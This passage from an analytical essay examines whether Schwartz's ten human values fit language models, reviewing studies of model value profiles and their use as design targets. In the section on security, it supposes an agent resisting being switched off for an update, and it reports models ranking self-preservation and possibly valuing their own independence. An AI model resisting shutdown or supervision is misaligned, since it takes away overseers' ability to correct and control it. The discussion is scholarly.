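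1. A model has something that does the work of the needs behind human values.
2. The values belong to one lasting subject.
3. That subject's priorities hold across situations.
4. The ten values cover what a model treats as important.
5. The name of each value means the same for a model as for a person.
6. A description of values can serve as a target for an agent.

Some uses of the theory don't need all six. Someone who only wants to sort texts by the values they express doesn't need the first three, but a designer writing a value profile for an agent needs most of the six.

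### Values without needs

Schwartz derives the ten values from biological needs and the needs of social interaction and groups, and he describes values as beliefs tied to emotion. Hedonism, whose goal is pleasure for oneself, is the clearest problem for a model. Personal security, which includes staying healthy and avoiding danger, is almost as hard to apply. Yet hedonism ranks among the top three values for seven of the 12 closed models that Zhang and colleagues list, and first for the open model Hunyuan-7B. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, doubt that such a score is meaningful evidence of a model's properties or behaviour.

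One reply is to use the categories only to describe how models behave. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text, and Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about models' inner states. A high hedonism score then means that a model answers like people who value pleasure, whether or not it can feel pleasure.

The reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up part of the theory. Human needs were meant to make the ten values universal, so without them researchers have to show separately that the categories suit models. The account of how values lead to action also changes. Schwartz thinks people feel drawn to actions that serve their important values, notice more of what bears on those values, and plan more thoroughly to attain them. A model might notice and plan in these ways without feeling drawn to anything,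 but nobody can assume that it does.

Some of Schwartz's values lose more of their meaning than others when applied to language models. Conformity and benevolence mostly concern how one treats other people, and an assistant deals with people constantly. Hedonism, however, is the pursuit of one's own pleasure. An agent that books its user a spa weekend serves the user's pleasure, so a scorer that counts the booking as hedonism is no longer using Schwartz's definition.

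### Whose profile it is

A person who answers a questionnaire at work and again at home is still the same person. A model's profile could belong to its weights (the numbers that training sets), to the assistant character that later training gives it, or to the role in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues combine these sources in a formula:

v = C(P, E)

Here v is the expressed profile, P is the model's prior (its weights), E is its environment (the prompt), and C is the reasoning that turns P and E into an answer.

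In their data, instruction tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human average but moved earlier Llama models in a quite different direction. Asking models to reason first made them 10% to 14% less responsive to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy, but 13% more responsive to risk. The same weights can therefore give different profiles with reasoning on or off.

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each combination of model and role prompt as a separate subject, so 33 models and 21 prompts give 693 subjects. GPT-4o prompted to value power and GPT-4o prompted to value tradition count as two subjects, as two people would. This suits agents, which usually work in a role, but it doesn't give a single profile that could be called "GPT-4o's values".

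Models show some continuity from one task to the next. Chetvergov and colleagues had models choose between an answer they had written earlier and ready-made alternatives. All 17 models that met the study's criteria preferred their own answer, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the alternative) to 1 (always their own). But they often preferred it even when its values differed from those in their ratings, so they may have been choosing a familiar style or the better answer.

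A workable solution is to assign the profile to the whole configuration: the weights, the prompt, the reasoning setting and the harness. Designers lose little by this, because they deploy a whole configuration anyway. But they have to measure the profile again whenever one part changes, including when the provider releases a new version of the model.

### Priorities that hold across situations

Schwartz's theory expects a person's value priorities to stay in the same order, even though their behavior varies with the situation. A job offer may activate achievement, for example, and a car accident may activate security. But the studies of stated profiles found that a model's order of priorities changes with its role and task.

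By one measure, models express their values as consistently as people do. Ye, Xie and colleagues, who developed the ValueLlama scorer, checked whether each statement in a text agreed with its author's overall position on a value. The statements agreed in 86.8% of cases for 17 models and 86.6% for human bloggers. The test is easy to pass, though, because an author who nearly always supports both security and benevolence would do very well on it even without a stable ranking of the two.

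In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim tested whether a fixed order of priorities describes how language models choose between values. He found that it describes some models well and others poorly. He used answers to 43,960 questions from *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), each of which sets two values against each other. He fitted the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength and predicts the winner of each pair from the difference in strength. The rankings correctly predicted 88.1% of new contests for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

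Huang and colleagues found that the values Claude expressed most evenly across tasks were transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness. They connect this with Schwartz's requirement that values apply across situations. The evenness partly reflects how common these values are, because the frequency of a rarer value varies more relative to its average. But if these are Claude's lasting priorities, Schwartz's theory has no separate category for any of them.

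### Lists built from what models write

The obvious way to look for missing values is to build a list from model output, as Biedma and colleagues did in 2024 with ValueLex. They asked models to list the words that best represent their value systems, varied settings such as temperature to get different respondents, and collected 745 distinct values. They treated words that often appeared in the same answer as related.

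Ye and colleagues criticise this method because direct questions invite socially desirable answers. They found no word in the list close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism. They also object that the relations between the words mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle. This last objection is weak, because the reason for building a new list is that models' values may have a different structure.

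Their own method adapts the psycho-lexical approach, which assumes that a language has words for the important differences between people. They took model outputs from four collections, including ValueLex, and had a model name the values behind each statement. This gave 1,183 distinct values, which they reduced to 123 by removing near-duplicates. They then wrote one advice question per value and asked each of the 693 subjects all 123 questions.

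ValueLlama then rated the answers. For each statement relevant to a value, the score is the probability that the statement supports the value minus the probability that it opposes the value. Principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that rise and fall together, produced five factors. The table gives their strongest correlations with Schwartz's values.

| Factor | Examples | Alpha | Correlations with Schwartz's values |
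|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 | Benevolence 0.65; universalism 0.41 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 | Security −0.78; conformity −0.72; self-direction 0.60 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 | Security 0.62; conformity 0.42 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 | Achievement 0.66 |
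| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 | Universalism 0.47 |

Four of the five resemble parts of Schwartz's circle, and risk-taking looks much like its axis from conservation to openness. Rationality is the most likely to be missing from the theory.

Ye and colleagues then compared their factors with Schwartz's values.

| Test | Four higher-order values | Ten basic values | Five factors |
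|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the scores (CFI, higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Error of fit (RMSEA, lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Picking the safer of two models | 81% | 74% | 87% |
| Harmlessness after training towards a target | – | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Helpfulness after the same training | – | 2.13 | 2.16 |

The new five-factor system did best on every measure except the error of fit. But none of the three systems fits well by the usual standard, a CFI of at least 0.90. The comparison also favours the five-factor system, because values that blurred its factors were dropped, whereas the 123 words were assigned to Schwartz's categories by text similarity. The accuracy of the safety predictions varied by 9 to 16 points, which is enough to account for most of the differences between the systems.

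The resemblance to Schwartz's circle is also doubtful. Twenty of the 21 prompts told the models to hold particular values from Schwartz's theory. Such prompts can produce a circle by themselves, as they did for Rozen and colleagues, although Ye and colleagues argue that telling a model to favour power doesn't determine how other values relate to one another.

Some of the structure in the results may come from the model that does the scoring. Ye, Xie and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama gives coherent results partly because it has learned how values relate to one another. When they applied it to 791 people's blogs, its scores for the four higher-order values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with scores from counting words in a dictionary of value words. Two measures of the same value in the same texts should agree more closely, even though counting words is a crude method.

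### Values in real conversations

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. They then used Claude to identify the values that its own responses expressed in each conversation. This produced 3,307 values in five groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions. The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

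The researchers found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's values, though some matches are loose. For stimulation, they suggest "playfulness and humor", among others. They conclude that AI systems may need their own value framework.

This is good evidence about which values Claude's tasks call for, but weaker evidence that models have values that people lack. The users in the same conversations most often expressed authenticity, efficiency, clarity and professionalism, which don't look much like Schwartz's list either. People who ask for help with a report care about clarity, whatever matters most to them in life. The study also counts any consideration that seems to shape a response as a value, which is a much wider definition than Schwartz's. If clarity is only a standard for doing a task well, the theory doesn't have to include it.

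In other settings, the theory fits models better than people. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human story morals and 2.6% of the models'. This may simply be because models state common values more openly. Coverage also depends on how readily the scorer assigns values. Ye and colleagues report that their 123 values covered all of 512 real conversations, while Schwartz's ten covered 93%, but their scorer found an average of 48 values per conversation, which makes full coverage easy.

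### Where accuracy, honesty and obedience belong

Designers of agents care a great deal about accuracy, honesty and obedience. Schwartz's questionnaires and definitions suggest a place for each on his circle of values, but they often suggest more than one.

| Quality | Nearest place in Schwartz's theory | Other possible places | Factor in Ye and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Self-direction of thought, if the goal is to understand | Achievement, if it is to look competent; benevolence, if it is to protect the user | Social responsibility |
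| Honesty and transparency | Benevolence, where the oldest questionnaire puts "honest" | Conformity, if a rule requires disclosure; universalism, if the public is owed it | Social responsibility |
| Obedience to a user | Conformity, which includes deference to bosses | Benevolence, if the agent obeys in order to help | No separate value; "rule-following" has its own factor |
| Neutrality | None | Universalism, as tolerance of other views | Rationality |

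Accuracy is the hardest value to place. Schwartz's original definition of achievement included showing competence, but in 2012 he and his colleagues narrowed it to success in the eyes of others. The narrower definition does not cover the accuracy of an agent that checks its figures when nobody will notice.

The theory sorts values by motive, so the same act can fall under several values. Researchers can ask people about their motives in a questionnaire, but an agent's designer often cares about the act itself and wants, for example, correct invoices whatever the reason for them. Requiring the agent to be accurate would then be more effective than raising its score for any of the ten values.

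Conformity covers deference to users, to the company that deploys the agent and to the law. Raising an agent's conformity doesn't determine which of these it should obey when they conflict.

### Whose security, and benevolence to whom

Even a value with a clear place on the circle may change its meaning when an agent holds it. Suppose the relief organisation gives its purchasing agent a high score for security, and a technician plans to switch the agent off overnight for an update, which would delay an order of insulin. If security means the patients' safety, the agent might ask to postpone the update. If it means the organisation's stability, the agent would have a reason to accept the update. If it means the agent's own safety, the agent would have a reason to resist being switched off.

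The refined theory separates personal from societal security, but "personal" security could still mean the user's or the agent's. This ambiguity could matter in practice, since Tim found that Claude models ranked "self-preservation" fairly high among undesirable values, though he warns that such labels are hard to interpret without reading the questions behind them. Security can also mean digital security, as it often did in Jin and colleagues' first examples.

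Benevolence concerns the welfare of people one meets often, so an agent needs an in-group before it can be benevolent. A chatbot that meets each user once has no obvious in-group. The purchasing agent might include its employer, the patients, or the supplier's agent it negotiates with every week. If it is benevolent towards the supplier's agent, it may accept a worse price. In CIVA, the simulated community, benevolence meant care for other agents, so the good effects of benevolence there don't show how a benevolent agent would treat a customer.

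Self-direction is ambiguous in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often promotes other people's autonomy, such as a patient's or a learner's. The high self-direction scores in many questionnaires might reflect either respect for users' choices or a preference for the model's own independence. These have very different implications for an agent that a person has to supervise.

A designer can remove much of the ambiguity by naming who benefits, such as "security of the patients' supply" or "benevolence towards the client". However, such a profile no longer matches human questionnaires, which leave the beneficiary at least partly open. Designers could sensibly use the specific version for instructions and the standard one for comparisons with people.

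### From a description to a target

Schwartz's theory describes how people's priorities differ and doesn't rank one profile above another. A designer who wants an agent to put universalism first needs a reason from outside the theory.

The human average may not be a neutral choice of value profile for an agent, because it depends on how values are measured. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that most societies have a similar average order of priorities, and power usually comes near the bottom in Schwartz's own questionnaires. In Zhang and colleagues' data, however, the average person's highest values are universalism, power and conformity. Common priorities may also be wrong for the agent's job. A purchasing agent, for example, doesn't need to want wealth and status as much as the average buyer does.

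Another option is to derive the target from people's choices between answers. Ye and colleagues looked for the profile closest to the answers people preferred and farthest from those they rejected. On a scale from −1 to 1, the result nearly matched an earlier hand-set target on eight of the ten values, but it had hedonism at 1 and achievement at 0, while the hand-set target had the reverse. The researchers call this a close match, although an agent that promotes pleasure differs from one that promotes success.

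Their five factors show a sharper conflict. The target for self-competence, based on the preference data, was the maximum, yet a higher self-competence score lowered a model's predicted safety. Rationality, rule-following and social responsibility had high targets and also raised predicted safety. Someone has to decide whether to follow the preferences or the safety scores on self-competence, because that choice can't be derived from either set of numbers.

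Some requirements need to be rules instead of priorities in a value profile, because one priority can outweigh another. An agent that values honesty highly might still forge an invoice if enough patients depended on it, so a designer who wants to exclude forgery needs a rule against it. Models' refusals already seem to work somewhat like rules. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that each model ranked highly, and this generally didn't change whether the model refused. The result is tentative because he wrote only ten of the original questions by hand and had Claude generate the rest.

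### Reasons to keep the theory

Because of these problems, a Schwartz profile can't be read as a full account of what a model values, but they don't show that another list would do better. Tim's rankings cover 3,302 values, including "dramatic craft" and "legal justice", and merging similar labels only reduced them to 2,940. Few people could read a profile that long or notice a mistake in it. Schwartz's ten values give designers, psychologists and auditors a shared vocabulary, to which they can add accuracy or obedience as separate items.

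Researchers also have decades of data on the ten values in people. A five-factor system built from models can show that one model takes more risks than another, but not whether either takes more risks than a typical nurse or Norwegian. Anyone who wants agents to represent a human population needs to compare them with people.

The theory also predicts trade-offs that a plain list of values leaves out. Schwartz describes an experiment in which 90 people in Israel divided money between themselves and another student. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% chose the cooperative split. In each of the other three groups, including people who rated both values high, only 35% to 43% did. This suggests that raising an agent's benevolence may not be enough to make it cooperative if it still values power highly. Whether this holds for agents is an open question, but the theory makes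 it testable.

For the same reason, the theory can fail visibly, as long as researchers fix their conditions in advance and don't explain away each misfit afterwards. Chetvergov and colleagues did this. They accepted that a model's ratings predict its choices only if at least 80% of its answers were usable in each of four collections of situations, the effect had the same direction in at least three collections, and it remained when any one collection was left out. Ten models met these conditions, but no model had enough usable data to support the stronger claim that its ratings and free answers share one value profile. Under a similar rule for the circle, a designer might keep the ten value names but stop using the circle to predict side effects if raising security in an agent doesn't lower stimulation more than conformity in decisions that name neither.
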